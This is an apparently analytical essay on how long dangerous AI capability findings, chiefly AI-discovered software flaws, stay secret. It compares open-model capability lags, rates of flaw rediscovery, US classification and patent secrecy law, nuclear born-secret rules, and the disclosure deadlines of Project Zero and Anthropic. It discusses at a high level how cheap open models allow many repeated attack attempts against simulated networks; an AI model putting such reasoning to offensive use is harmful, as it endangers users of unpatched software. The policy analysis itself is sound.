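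Later measurements do not show a steady narrowing. In October 2026, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on an Epoch index limited to cyber skills and found GLM-5.3 level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different general index and got a much smaller figure. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, a closed model had reached the same score only 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because it grows daily until someone releases a better open model. A developer that planned around the 64-day figure would therefore have relied on the smallest gap in the cycle.

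The gap also depends on the skill. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the open model Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and that it trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. The evaluation company Vals found a smaller difference when it had models break into simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model met 81% of objectives and DeepSeek, an open model, met 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a report in *WIRED*. In the harder of two scenarios, they met 27 and 21 of 31 objectives, respectively. The ability to write browser exploits may therefore stay exclusive for longer than the ability to move through a badly defended network.

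When the best models are improving quickly, a model can be only a few months behind them and still be much less capable. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models, while AISI placed it only four to seven months behind. Both can be right, because the largest jumps in capability came in April, after the release of the models that GLM-5.2 had matched.

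For hacking skills, four to seven months seems the most useful estimate of how long a finding can stay secret. A 90-day embargo is shorter than that, but repairing the Glasswing findings takes longer, since most were still unpublished after seven months.

### Why a lag is not a rediscovery rate

A model lag estimates when other people will have a comparable tool, but not how often they will use it to find the same thing. A large program may contain hundreds of flaws, and a team with an equally good model may search a different program or find different flaws in the same one. A particular flaw can therefore stay secret long after open models catch up.

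A dangerous finding can also become known much earlier. A skilled human might find it without AI, or an intelligence service or a rival company with an unreleased model might find it. The lag figures miss these cases because they compare only public releases. Anthropic and OpenAI both found weaknesses in internet cryptography while testing unreleased models, so the gap between their discoveries may have been very short. But the joint statement does not say whether the weaknesses were the same, and outsiders cannot calculate the gap without the discovery dates.

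AISI's comparisons use average performance, but an attacker needs to succeed only once. At list prices, one long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Many of those attempts would probably fail at the same step, but if failures are partly due to chance, a weaker model can find a flaw well before its average score matches the stronger model's.

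For a specific flaw, it may be best to combine the two mathematical models and let the rate jump when capable open models arrive. Suppose the half-life is one year for the first four months and one month after that. The chance that the flaw is still secret would be 79% after four months, 40% after five and 20% after six. These numbers are again only illustrative, but with odds like these, a holder choosing between finishing in month four and finishing in month six should probably give up a good deal to finish in month four.

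### How often two people find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017, well before AI models could find serious flaws, gave conflicting estimates of how often different people independently discover the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, examined about 200 exploits for zero-day flaws from a private stockpile. It estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws, including ones in web browsers and the Android phone system. It estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are found independently by at least two people within a year.

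Much of the conflict comes from what each team counted. Ablon and Bogart studied a private stockpile, whose owners have good reason to keep flaws that others are unlikely to find. They could see a rediscovery only if someone made the flaw public, so their figures would not include an attacker who found it and said nothing. Herr and his colleagues used records of flaws that people had reported to software makers, including duplicate reports. Many people search popular products, often for the same cash rewards, so they are more likely to find the same flaws.

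If the rediscovery rate is constant, half of all secret flaws would be rediscovered within about 12 years at 5.7% a year, and within three to four years at 15% to 20%. About 99% would go 90 days without being rediscovered at the lower rate, and about 95% at the higher rates. Rediscovery was therefore a weak argument against a 90-day embargo in 2017, whichever study was closer to the truth. Flaws that an AI model finds in widely used open-source software probably resemble the ones Herr and his colleagues studied, because many other people are searching the same code.

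There is little direct evidence from 2026 on whether AI tools have raised these rates. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security researcher Himanshu Anand argues that someone who finds a flaw can no longer assume they are probably the only one who has seen it. This is one experienced practitioner's judgement, and a count of duplicate reports would be stronger evidence.

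Anthropic's own search also suggests more collisions, since Carlini and colleagues had to steer the copies of Mythos Preview away from the same bugs. Similarly, two security teams that use the same public model with similar prompts may be more likely to find the same flaw than two people working by hand. Teams with different models may collide less often. Defenders also use the tools to find and patch flaws, and a flaw that has been patched everywhere is no longer worth finding.

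Short embargoes would still have some use even if these rates rose sharply. If AI tools had multiplied the higher of the 2017 rates by five, about 76% of flaws would still be secret after 90 days, but only about a third after a year.

### How know-how spreads

Some findings consist of a method, such as a better way to prompt a model or a cheaper way to train one. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examined how techniques for building and improving AI systems get out. A developer can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, but know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories, and an employee can often explain it in a conversation.

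Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways an adversary could obtain such know-how. The experts they consulted rated the routes that involve people as highly feasible even for the least capable adversaries. An employee may say too much at a conference or over dinner, which network security can't prevent. The study relies on expert judgement and a literature review, so it gives no leak rate for the survival formula, but it supports the view that a method is harder to keep secret than a set of weights. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

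Developers can still reduce the risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the basic protections close to ordinary good practice and recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. The strongest protections would restrict researchers' travel and communication and might require government help. A company is unlikely to accept those restrictions for a finding it plans to publish in 90 days.

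Rivals may also develop the same capability without a leak, because training becomes more efficient. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, a rival with a quarter of the original developer's computing power could reach the same level after about 16 months. If someone leaked the method behind one of those improvements, the rival could reach it sooner.

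An elicitation method is even easier to pass on than a training method, since the recipient needs only an existing model. A developer that wants to withhold such a method should probably assume it will stay secret for less time than a single software flaw would, and give it to defenders within weeks.

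## Time limits in government classification

In late 1969 the Pentagon asked a group of scientists how long its secrets were likely to last. They guessed that the most important ones might last a year, and they recommended an expiry date for nearly every classified technical document. US law limits the length of secrecy in some areas but not others. Presidents have required end dates on most classified documents. Patent law allows the government to order an inventor to keep an invention secret for a year, and to renew the order indefinitely. Nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment anyone works it out, with no end date.

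### The Seitz report

The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired the group, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. Its members included weapons-program insiders such as Edward Teller, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb. In its report to the Secretary of Defense, the task force guessed that tightly controlled information would stay secret for perhaps five years on average, and it advised the Pentagon not to count on more than one year for vital information (Defense Science Board, 1970).

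The task force had examples but no data on how long secrets last. The Soviet Union learned of American wartime work on nuclear weapons very quickly despite the strictest classification. Britain and China each developed hydrogen weapons without much delay, although both superpowers had gone to great expense to keep the technology to themselves. The task force thought a capable group could often rediscover technical information once it decided the effort was worthwhile.

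The task force also thought that secrecy slowed American work. The US lead in microwave electronics and computing had grown after the government released its wartime research in 1946, and work on civilian reactors sped up when the government declassified the field in the mid-1950s. The task force wrote that classification may be "more effective in withholding information from our friends than from potential enemies".

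The task force's main remedy was a time limit. Whoever classified a document would have to justify the decision in writing and set a date for automatic declassification, generally one to five years away. Only clear evidence that circumstances had changed would justify an extension. Much of the Pentagon's Top Secret technical material was then scheduled to become public after 12 years, which the task force called much too long for most items. It estimated that shorter terms and stricter selection could cut the volume of classified technical information by as much as 90%, and that officials could then guard the rest properly.

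The task force made some exceptions, including one for major weaknesses in systems already in use. It thought restricting information about these weaknesses was essential, particularly before a remedy was complete, as long as the restriction did not stop people from recognising or fixing the problem. The same reasoning applies to an unpatched software flaw.

Some members wanted to go much further, believing the country might gain more than it lost from complete openness in all areas, even if no other country followed. The task force as a whole rejected this mostly because it agreed that public attitudes and existing laws made it impractical at the time. It did not claim to have shown that full openness would be dangerous.

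### Secrets with an end date

Most US classification rests on executive orders, which a president can replace without a vote in Congress. Franklin Roosevelt issued the first in 1940, according to *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* (Kosar, 2009). The five orders since 1972 have set very different rules for how long information stays classified.

| Order | Usual term | Longer terms | Who could extend |
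|---|---|---|---|
| 11652, Nixon, 1972 | 10 years for Top Secret, 8 for Secret, 6 for Confidential | Four exempt categories, with a general limit of 30 years | Officials with Top Secret authority; past 30 years, only the head of the department |
| 12065, Carter, 1978 | Up to 6 years | Up to 20 years, or 30 for information from foreign governments | Senior officials to 20 years; then agency heads, for up to 10 years at a time |
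| 12356, Reagan, 1982 | As long as national security required | No fixed limit | Agencies, for single documents or whole categories |
| 12958, Clinton, 1995 | 10 years, unless an earlier date was possible | Exempt categories, with a general limit of 25 years for historical records | Classifying officials, for up to 10 years at a time; past 25 years, agency heads |
| 13526, Obama, 2009 | 10 years, unless an earlier date is possible | Up to 25 years; up to 50 or more for some exempt records | Classifying officials to 25 years; then agency heads, subject to a panel drawn from several agencies |

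Richard Nixon's *Executive Order No. 11652* (1972) made automatic dates for downgrading and declassification the general rule, though its terms were longer than Seitz's group had wanted. A Top Secret document written in March 1973 would drop to Secret at the end of 1975 and to Confidential at the end of 1977, then become public at the end of 1983, without anyone having to review it.

An official with authority to classify documents as Top Secret could exempt a document from the declassification schedule if it fell into one of four categories. The first was information that a foreign government had supplied in confidence. The second was information about cryptography, intelligence sources and methods, or a subject that a statute already covered. The third was information about a system, plan, installation, project or foreign relations matter that needed continuing protection, and the fourth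 was information whose release would put a person in immediate danger. The official had to name the category in writing and give a date or event for declassification "unless impossible". After ten years anyone could ask for a review. The third category was broad enough to cover most weapons projects, so the schedule depended heavily on officials using exemptions sparingly.

Jimmy Carter wrote in his *Statement on Issuing Executive Order 12065 Concerning National Security Information* that the government still classified too much information, and "for too long". *Executive Order 12065* (Carter, 1978) shortened the ordinary term to six years and required any document with a longer term to carry the name of the official who had authorised that term and the reason for it. Only the head of an agency or another official designated by the president could keep a document secret beyond 20 years, and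 they could not delegate the decision. Even information that still met the test for secrecy could be released if the public interest in disclosure outweighed the likely damage.

Ronald Reagan dropped the fixed term. His order let officials classify information for as long as they believed national security required, and set an end date only when they could determine one (*Reagan EO*). Documents that earlier presidents had marked for review also stayed secret until somebody reviewed them, so they could remain secret indefinitely if nobody did. Reagan presented the change as better protection "without permitting excessive classification" (Reagan Library, 1982).

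Bill Clinton brought back declassification dates after the Cold War. The preamble to his order, *Classified National Security Information*, cites dramatic changes in the threats the country faced. If an official could not name an earlier date or event for declassification, the limit was ten years, though officials could extend it or claim an exemption. Clinton also made historically valuable records public automatically after 25 years unless an agency head exempted them. George W. Bush amended the order in 2003 but kept the basic design. Under his version of *Executive Order 12958*, officials still had to try to choose a date or event that matched how long the information would remain sensitive. The subjects they could classify included the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure relating to national security.

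Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) kept the 25-year rule and added that no information may remain classified indefinitely. The order still appears to be in force. The Biden administration planned to publish revised rules before the end of 2024, according to Klein's *AI and Declassification* (2024), but neither Biden nor Trump seems to have issued a replacement.

Even the shortest of these standard terms is far longer than a dangerous AI finding is likely to stay secret. If rivals are four to seven months behind in hacking skills, a six-year term will outlast the secret by more than five years. But an official can instead have the secrecy end with an event, such as every affected agency having installed a patch. That would suit a software flaw much better than a number of years, provided someone is responsible for noticing when the event has happened.

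The orders also don't cover most discoveries by companies. Under Carter's order, officials could not classify the product of private research that used no classified information unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. Obama's order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. It would not normally cover a flaw that Anthropic finds by itself in a web browser, but it would cover one that the company's model finds in a classified government system, as happened in 2026.

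### What happens on the date

An automatic declassification date ends secrecy only if people can do the work needed to release the records. Under *Executive Order 13526*, historically valuable records become declassified on 31 December of their 25th year "whether or not the records have been reviewed", unless an exemption applies. In practice, agencies want to check for exempt material before releasing anything. Since the late 1990s, Congress has also required them to check old files for nuclear weapons information, whose classification does not expire. An archive then has to find and process the records before the public can read them.

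Klein, a former chairman of the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, writes that agencies often lack the staff to finish their reviews by the 25-year mark, and the amount of material is growing. Bill Clinton's presidential library holds about 4 terabytes of digital information, while Barack Obama's holds about 250.

The Pentagon has a similar problem with paper records. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* describes a memo of 5 October 2026 in which Deputy Secretary Feinberg complained that outdated procedures were causing incorrect classifications and trapping vital data. An earlier Air Force notice had put the department's hard-copy backlog at about 140 million pages. One reviewer spending two minutes on each page and working 2,000 hours a year would need about 2,300 years to clear it. Feinberg ordered a trial of AI tools to speed up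 the work.

Automation has already helped the State Department, which trained models on its reviewers' past decisions. By 2024 these models had reviewed more than 450,000 diplomatic cables. Klein expects this to make human reviewers more productive, but warns that the same technology may make agencies more reluctant to release documents. A foreign intelligence service could train a language model on stolen and published American documents and have it guess the words behind a black redaction box. The box shows roughly how long the hidden text is, and the surrounding sentences narrow the possibilities. An agency can't know how good such guesses will be in a few years, so even a release that seems safe now may look risky.

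Klein doesn't recommend releasing much less, because that would damage public trust too much. For new documents, he suggests replacing the black box with a short general description in brackets, which hides the length of the censored text. A developer that publishes a partly censored report on a dangerous capability would have the same problem and could use the same technique.

Officials also have a personal reason to keep documents secret. According to *Major Reviews of the U.S. Secrecy System*, a House subcommittee under John Moss concluded in 1958 that Pentagon officials classified too much largely because the department punished them for classifying too little but never for classifying too much. The subcommittee recommended a future date or event on every classified document, 14 years before Nixon's order. In 1985 a Pentagon commission was still asking for a five-year limit on keeping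 classified documents, except those of permanent value. In September 2026, Lauren Harper called the declassification system broken in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Secrecy can also end earlier than planned. In July 2026 President Trump said that Bill Pulte, a member of his administration, could declassify "whatever" he wanted. A former official quoted in *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) warned that careless use of this power could expose cyber exploits and get people killed. A company that tells the government about an unpatched flaw in confidence cannot rely on the promised disclosure date if one official can release the information at will.

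End dates still put the burden of justification on whoever wants more secrecy, and they give historians and journalists a date to start asking for release. They work over decades, though. A backlog of a few months hardly matters for a diplomatic cable from 1998, but it would be longer than the useful life of many AI findings.

### Orders that the government can renew

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private inventors whom the executive orders mostly do not cover. When someone applies for a patent on an invention in which the government has no property interest, the Patent Office sends the application to the defence agencies most likely to be concerned, and their staff study it. If an agency considers publication "detrimental to the national security", it can ask for a secrecy order, which the Patent Office must then issue.

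While a secrecy order is in force, the inventor cannot publish the invention or obtain the patent. An inventor who breaches the order can be prosecuted and lose any right to a patent. The order lasts for up to a year, but the agency that requested it can renew it any number of times, as long as it still thinks the national interest requires secrecy. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation for the damage the order causes. The Patent Office can lift the order and issue the patent only when the agency withdraws its request.

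For most of the law's early history, the annual review did not happen. Congress had let orders stay in force without review during a national emergency and for six months afterwards, and the emergency President Truman declared in December 1950 because of the Korean War did not formally end for decades. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), reviews were suspended for 27 years, until March 1979. The number of orders in force rose from 3,435 in mid-1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958, and stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for the next two decades.

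Secrecy orders on patent applications come up for renewal every year, but few of them end. In 2017, nearly 5,800 orders were in force and about 30 were lifted, or roughly one in 200, according to Patent Office figures obtained by the Federation of American Scientists. If every order had the same chance of ending each year, half would still be in force after about 140 years. In practice, agencies probably lift some orders within a few years and renew others almost automatically.

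This is partly because officials tie the order to the classification system. The House committee quoted a draft letter in which the military's patent board explained that secrecy continues, and is renewed every year, until no part of the application is classified. The yearly decision then depends on a marking that someone else made, possibly long ago.

A secrecy order on a patent application sometimes outlasts the classification of the invention. In 1963 the government imposed a secrecy order on the Conductron Corporation's patent application for radar-absorbing tiles, which the company made for the F-111 aircraft. The tiles were also classified, and by 1970 Conductron had 27,000 pounds of scrap that it couldn't simply throw away. Destroying the waste tiles at various sites would have cost the Air Force around $650,000, so it declassified them that September. The secrecy order stayed in force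 until February 1975, more than four years after the tiles were declassified.

Inventors have had little success in challenging such orders. The House committee found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate or tested the law against the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Defense Department had received only 29 claims for compensation since 1945, about one for every thousand orders that the patent board requested, and had rejected ten. The agencies argued that an inventor whose only possible customer was the government had suffered no loss.

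The law usefully distinguishes a thing from its description. A Navy patent lawyer told Congress in 1950 that he could give anyone a barrel of the Navy's new ship paint and defy them to work out how to make it in any reasonable time. The patent application still deserved secrecy, he said, because it "is a book which tells the complete story". An AI company may be in a similar position when it offers a model to the public but withholds the training method. Unlike buyers of paint, however, customers can question a model as often as they like, and some of its answers may help them reconstruct the method.

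Yearly renewal could still be adapted for AI findings if someone outside the agency that requested secrecy had to approve it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act, that agency also decides whether to continue the secrecy, and courts have not examined its reasons. For a dangerous capability, the order could lapse unless an independent reviewer agreed each month that defenders were still making progress.

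### The fission papers

Physicists tried to keep nuclear research secret before any government did. In early 1939 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported from Berlin that uranium struck by neutrons produced much lighter elements, and physicists soon recognised that the atoms were splitting. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that if each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. He asked colleagues in the US and France not to publish their measurements of these neutrons, so that Nazi Germany could not use them.

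Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, thought the danger was remote and disliked Szilard's plan, but he agreed to delay publishing. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused. His group published its evidence for the extra neutrons in *Nature* that March, and its estimate of their number in April. The American groups then had little reason to wait, so they published their own results. Szilard's plan needed everyone capable of the experiment to agree, so Joliot-Curie's refusal ended it.

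The second attempt, in 1940, went better. After war had broken out in Europe, the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee through the National Research Council, an American scientific body. Journal editors sent it papers on fission, and it asked authors to delay publication if the results looked sensitive. Journals could record the date they received a paper, so the author would still get credit for being first when it was published. This removed one of the main reasons for refusing, at least for researchers who trusted the arrangement. The committee had no legal power. Before it was formed, some important work had still been published, including a June 1940 paper on the newly discovered element 93.

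Withholding research may have slowed the German nuclear programme. Fermi's group found that very pure graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor, and Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish the result. German physicists measured graphite that was probably impure, concluded it was unsuitable and relied on scarce heavy water. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the programme, which had many other problems.

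In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, and an American journal printed a short notice of the result. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then an air force lieutenant stationed near Voronezh, went to the university library to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He concluded from this silence that they were building a bomb in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union build one too.

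Soviet spies in Britain had already sent their government reports on the subject before Flerov's letter, but his inference was still correct. He could tell from the missing papers that the work existed and was important, but not how to do it. Outsiders might draw a similar inference if several AI developers suddenly stopped publishing on one subject. The developers could make the gap less obvious by adopting a publication delay before they have anything to hide and applying it to harmless results as well.

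### Restricted Data

After the war the US government replaced the physicists' voluntary system with law. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, when the country was deciding how to handle the secrets of the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme that had divided its staff into compartments. Congress rewrote the act in 1954. The law created a category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear materials that fuel them, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except data the government has declassified.

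In ordinary classification, an official looks at information and decides to restrict it. Information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is restricted as soon as it exists, which is why people call it "born secret" or "born classified". The definition applies regardless of who had the idea or whether the government paid for it. On a literal reading, a student who worked out a new weapon design from library books would be holding secret information, even if no official had ever seen it.

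Restricted Data also has no automatic end. Carter explicitly left the Atomic Energy Act out of his order, and the end dates in later orders do not apply to it either. The data stays secret until officials decide to release it, which they sometimes do on a large scale, as with civilian reactor research in the 1950s. The difference is justified because no fix can protect a city from a nuclear weapon, and a working design from 1950 would still be useful to a state without nuclear weapons.

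The best-known test of the law came in 1979, when Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin political magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He said he had pieced it together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants, without access to classified documents. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data regardless of where he had found the information. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, barred the magazine from publishing the article. He accepted that this was an extraordinary restraint on the press, but thought that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war.

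The magazine appealed. During the case, a researcher working for the defence found reports with sensitive weapons information on the open shelves of a library at the Los Alamos laboratory. In September, a Madison newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

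The injunction had delayed the article by about six months. Nobody could use the time to build a defence, and the dispute drew far more attention to the subject than a small magazine normally would. No appeals court ever decided whether the government may forbid people to publish secrets they worked out themselves, so the most important legal question about born-secret rules remains open. The case also suggests that such rules are hard to enforce when several people outside the government can assemble the information independently.

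### Born-secret rules for AI research

The proposals that draw on this history are mostly meant to stop research, whereas temporary secrecy is meant to give defenders time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Its draft agreement, led by the US and China, would limit the computing power used to train AI models. Better algorithms would gradually undermine this limit because they need less computing power for the same result, so the agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify. The halt would last until developers could proceed safely, which might take decades.

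In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check that researchers were complying and lists 28 possible mechanisms, citing the nuclear rules as precedents for two of them. One is to keep today's algorithms and training data from spreading, for which he cites the born-secret doctrine. The other is to make researchers submit results for official review before publication, for which he also cites the Invention Secrecy Act. The government has already classified some of its own AI work. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* (2026) explains that a presidential order of June 2026 called for a classified benchmark of models' cyber skills. A born-secret rule would go much further, because it would also cover what private researchers discover by themselves.

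Scher has some grounds for thinking that restrictions could work. He estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable AI systems. Many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need large amounts of computing power, which is easier to detect. He guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on this research to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

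Scher's paper also gives many of the arguments against relying on secrecy. He concedes that algorithmic secrets, which are often small pieces of knowledge, are hard to secure. He cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations used in two large language models with less computing power than eight advanced AI chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Governments could catch someone who tried to use such an idea at full scale on monitored chips, but preventing its discovery would be much harder.

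Scher warns that governments could also misuse the mechanisms for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could damage research they had not intended to restrict. The risk depends partly on what the law covers, which he deliberately leaves open. Nuclear weapons design is a fairly distinct subject with few civilian uses, but a method that makes an AI model learn faster may be just as useful for medical imaging as for superintelligence, and many computer scientists publish their code as they work. A broad rule would make much of the field potential Restricted Data, while a narrow one would miss ideas whose importance becomes clear only later.

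Seitz's group would probably have objected too. It thought secrecy was most valuable close to production and least valuable in research, where secrecy kept ideas from the people best able to improve them. Supporters of a halt could reply that they want to slow this research down. That is a fair answer if superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe, but it doesn't apply to a developer that wants outside experts to help fix a problem quickly.

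For the same reason, born-secret rules would suit dangerous capability findings poorly. Suppose Congress applied them to methods that AI models use to attack software. A model might find a flaw overnight in a program that volunteers in five countries maintain. The model's description of the flaw would become secret before anyone had read it, and the model's developer could be committing a crime by sending it to the volunteers, who have no clearances. Congress could exempt people who need the information to repair the flaw and end the secrecy once the repair is in use. But the law would then roughly duplicate what software companies already do by agreement, with criminal penalties added.

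## Time limits in the disclosure of software flaws

Software companies and security researchers set much shorter time limits on secrecy than governments do, mostly without any law. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the people who can repair it, gives them a fixed time to do so, called the disclosure window, and then publishes the details. The window has usually been 90 days. In November 2026, two prominent finders of flaws, Google and Anthropic, announced that they would move to 30 days, Google for nearly all the flaws its researchers report and Anthropic for serious ones.

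### From private report to publication

The report goes to the vendor, which is the company or volunteer project that maintains the software. It explains where the flaw is and how to reproduce it, and the time limit runs from the day the finder sends it. The vendor confirms the flaw, then writes, tests and releases a patch. Many finders wait a few more weeks before publishing the details, to give users time to install the patch. Once the details are public, security teams elsewhere can check that the patch works, look for similar flaws in other programs and write rules that detect attacks. If the vendor misses the deadline, the finder publishes the details even if there is no patch.

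Researchers call the time between a patch's release and its installation the patch gap. An earlier delay can matter as much, according to Willis (2025), writing for Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. A chip company may finish a fix long before phone makers build it into their updates, and phone owners are exposed in the meantime.

Project Zero therefore began a trial in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publicly names the vendor and the product and gives the date when the deadline expires, but withholds the technical details. Phone makers then know that a fix should be coming and can ask for it.

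### Why the finder sets the date

Because a vendor pays for the repair while its users bear most of the damage from an attack, a vendor that controlled the publication date would have little to lose by waiting. Project Zero (2019) explained that a repair would not be urgent if only the vendor and the finder knew about the flaw, but that attackers were finding or buying many of the same flaws. A deadline that the finder enforces alone discourages delay, because customers will learn that the vendor left the flaw open.

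Such a threat works best when the finder rarely has to carry it out. By 2020, vendors were fixing 97.7% of Project Zero's reported flaws within 90 days, according to a team statement quoted in Security Magazine. Project Zero picks serious flaws and at that time found only a few a year in each target, so a volunteer-run software project that receives hundreds of reports might fix a much smaller share in time.

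Google times disclosure differently for flaws that outsiders report in its own products. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company will automatically publish reports submitted from December 2026 that earn a reward of $10,000 or more, but no sooner than 30 days after the fix. Because the waiting period starts with the fix, it doesn't pressure Google to make one. That pressure has to come from the finder, whom Google allows to publish after reasonable notice.

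Vendors object that a finder who enforces a deadline risks other people's security. An unfixed flaw is easier to attack once its details are public, and the users who suffer had no say in the date. The finder also can't know how hard the flaw is to fix. Defenders of deadlines usually answer that users are already in danger if attackers know about the flaw, and that many vendors would take longer without a deadline. Both sides may be right about different flaws, which is why the time allowed before disclosure matters so much.

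### Project Zero's 90 days

In 2020 Project Zero tried publishing every flaw on day 90, even if the vendor had fixed it earlier. It hoped vendors would patch sooner to give users more time to update. Willis (2021) reported that patching did not speed up much and that vendors still worried that details would come out before most users had installed the fix.

Project Zero switched to a rule it called 90+30. If a vendor released a patch within 90 days, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the details. *90+30 policy* gives the examples of a patch on day 47, with publication on day 77, and a patch on day 83, with publication on day 113. If the vendor missed the deadline, Project Zero published on day 90 unless it had granted the vendor a 14-day grace period. Willis expected to shorten the terms to 84 and 28 days in 2022 and to keep reducing them, but the rule stayed at 90+30 until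 November 2026.

Silvanovich (2026) announced its replacement in *Policy and Disclosure*. She argued that language models help attackers find flaws faster and make it more likely that several people find the same one. Attackers can also work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days create "a false sense of secrecy". Her team was now finding several flaws a week in software where it had once found a few a year, and it could no longer negotiate over each one.

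Under its new rule, Project Zero publishes a flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists, and no longer allows a grace period. *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the limit as 90 days for now, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028. Separate terms apply if attackers are already using a flaw, if someone else has published it, or if the vendor asks for publication. Hardware flaws may still get more time, as the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown did.

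The first stage closely resembles the 2020 trial, which had not made vendors much faster. But Project Zero now has a stronger case for it, because the argument no longer depends on vendors responding to the incentive. If a patch reveals the flaw anyway, hiding the description for another month mostly hinders defenders.

Project Zero also stopped letting its own judgement of whether a flaw was fixed affect the disclosure date. It had often gone back and forth with a vendor several times over one report, and it expected this to get harder as vendors tried remedies other than patches, such as temporarily switching off part of a program.

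Vendors persuaded Project Zero to phase the change in. They warned that a sudden switch would expose unfixed flaws, push them to fix Project Zero's findings before more severe ones, and lead some vendors to stop trying. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys called this a fair response but said the alternative was "letting attackers set the deadline".

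### Anthropic's two policies

Anthropic's new terms apply to flaws that it reports from 1 January 2027. Earlier reports keep the old ones.

| Term | Reports before 1 January 2027 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for critical and high severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Deadline if attackers are using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |
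| Extension for a maintainer who is making progress | 14 days | 14 days |
| Silence before Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

The new policy, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, also allows 7 extra days for a flaw under attack if the maintainer is working on it. Anthropic can adjust any deadline in extenuating circumstances. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* adds that the company will agree separate timetables for hard-to-update software, such as that used in critical infrastructure, and that the policy does not cover AI findings no human has reviewed.

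If a maintainer patches a serious flaw on day 20, Anthropic would normally publish the full details on day 50. Without a patch, it would publish on day 30, or on day 44 with the extension. The longer secrecy rewards maintainers who meet the deadline. From 2028, Project Zero would publish on day 30 with or without a patch.

The wording of Anthropic's policy is less clear than this example. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity, of the security firm VulnCheck, pointed out that under the old policy Anthropic would release details after 90 days or when a patch came out, "whichever comes first", but another clause said it would wait 45 days after the patch. The new policy has the same two clauses with shorter time limits. Anthropic may mean that it shares some details with defenders at once and the rest later, but the policy should make its meaning clear to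 maintainers.

The companies also disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect the time limit. Project Zero ignores severity because it doesn't change how likely attackers are to find the flaw. Severity raises the damage if attackers find the flaw during the embargo, but it equally raises the damage if the finder publishes before a repair, so it gives no clear reason for a shorter or longer window. A better reason for Anthropic's rule is that overloaded maintainers need to know which flaws to repair first.

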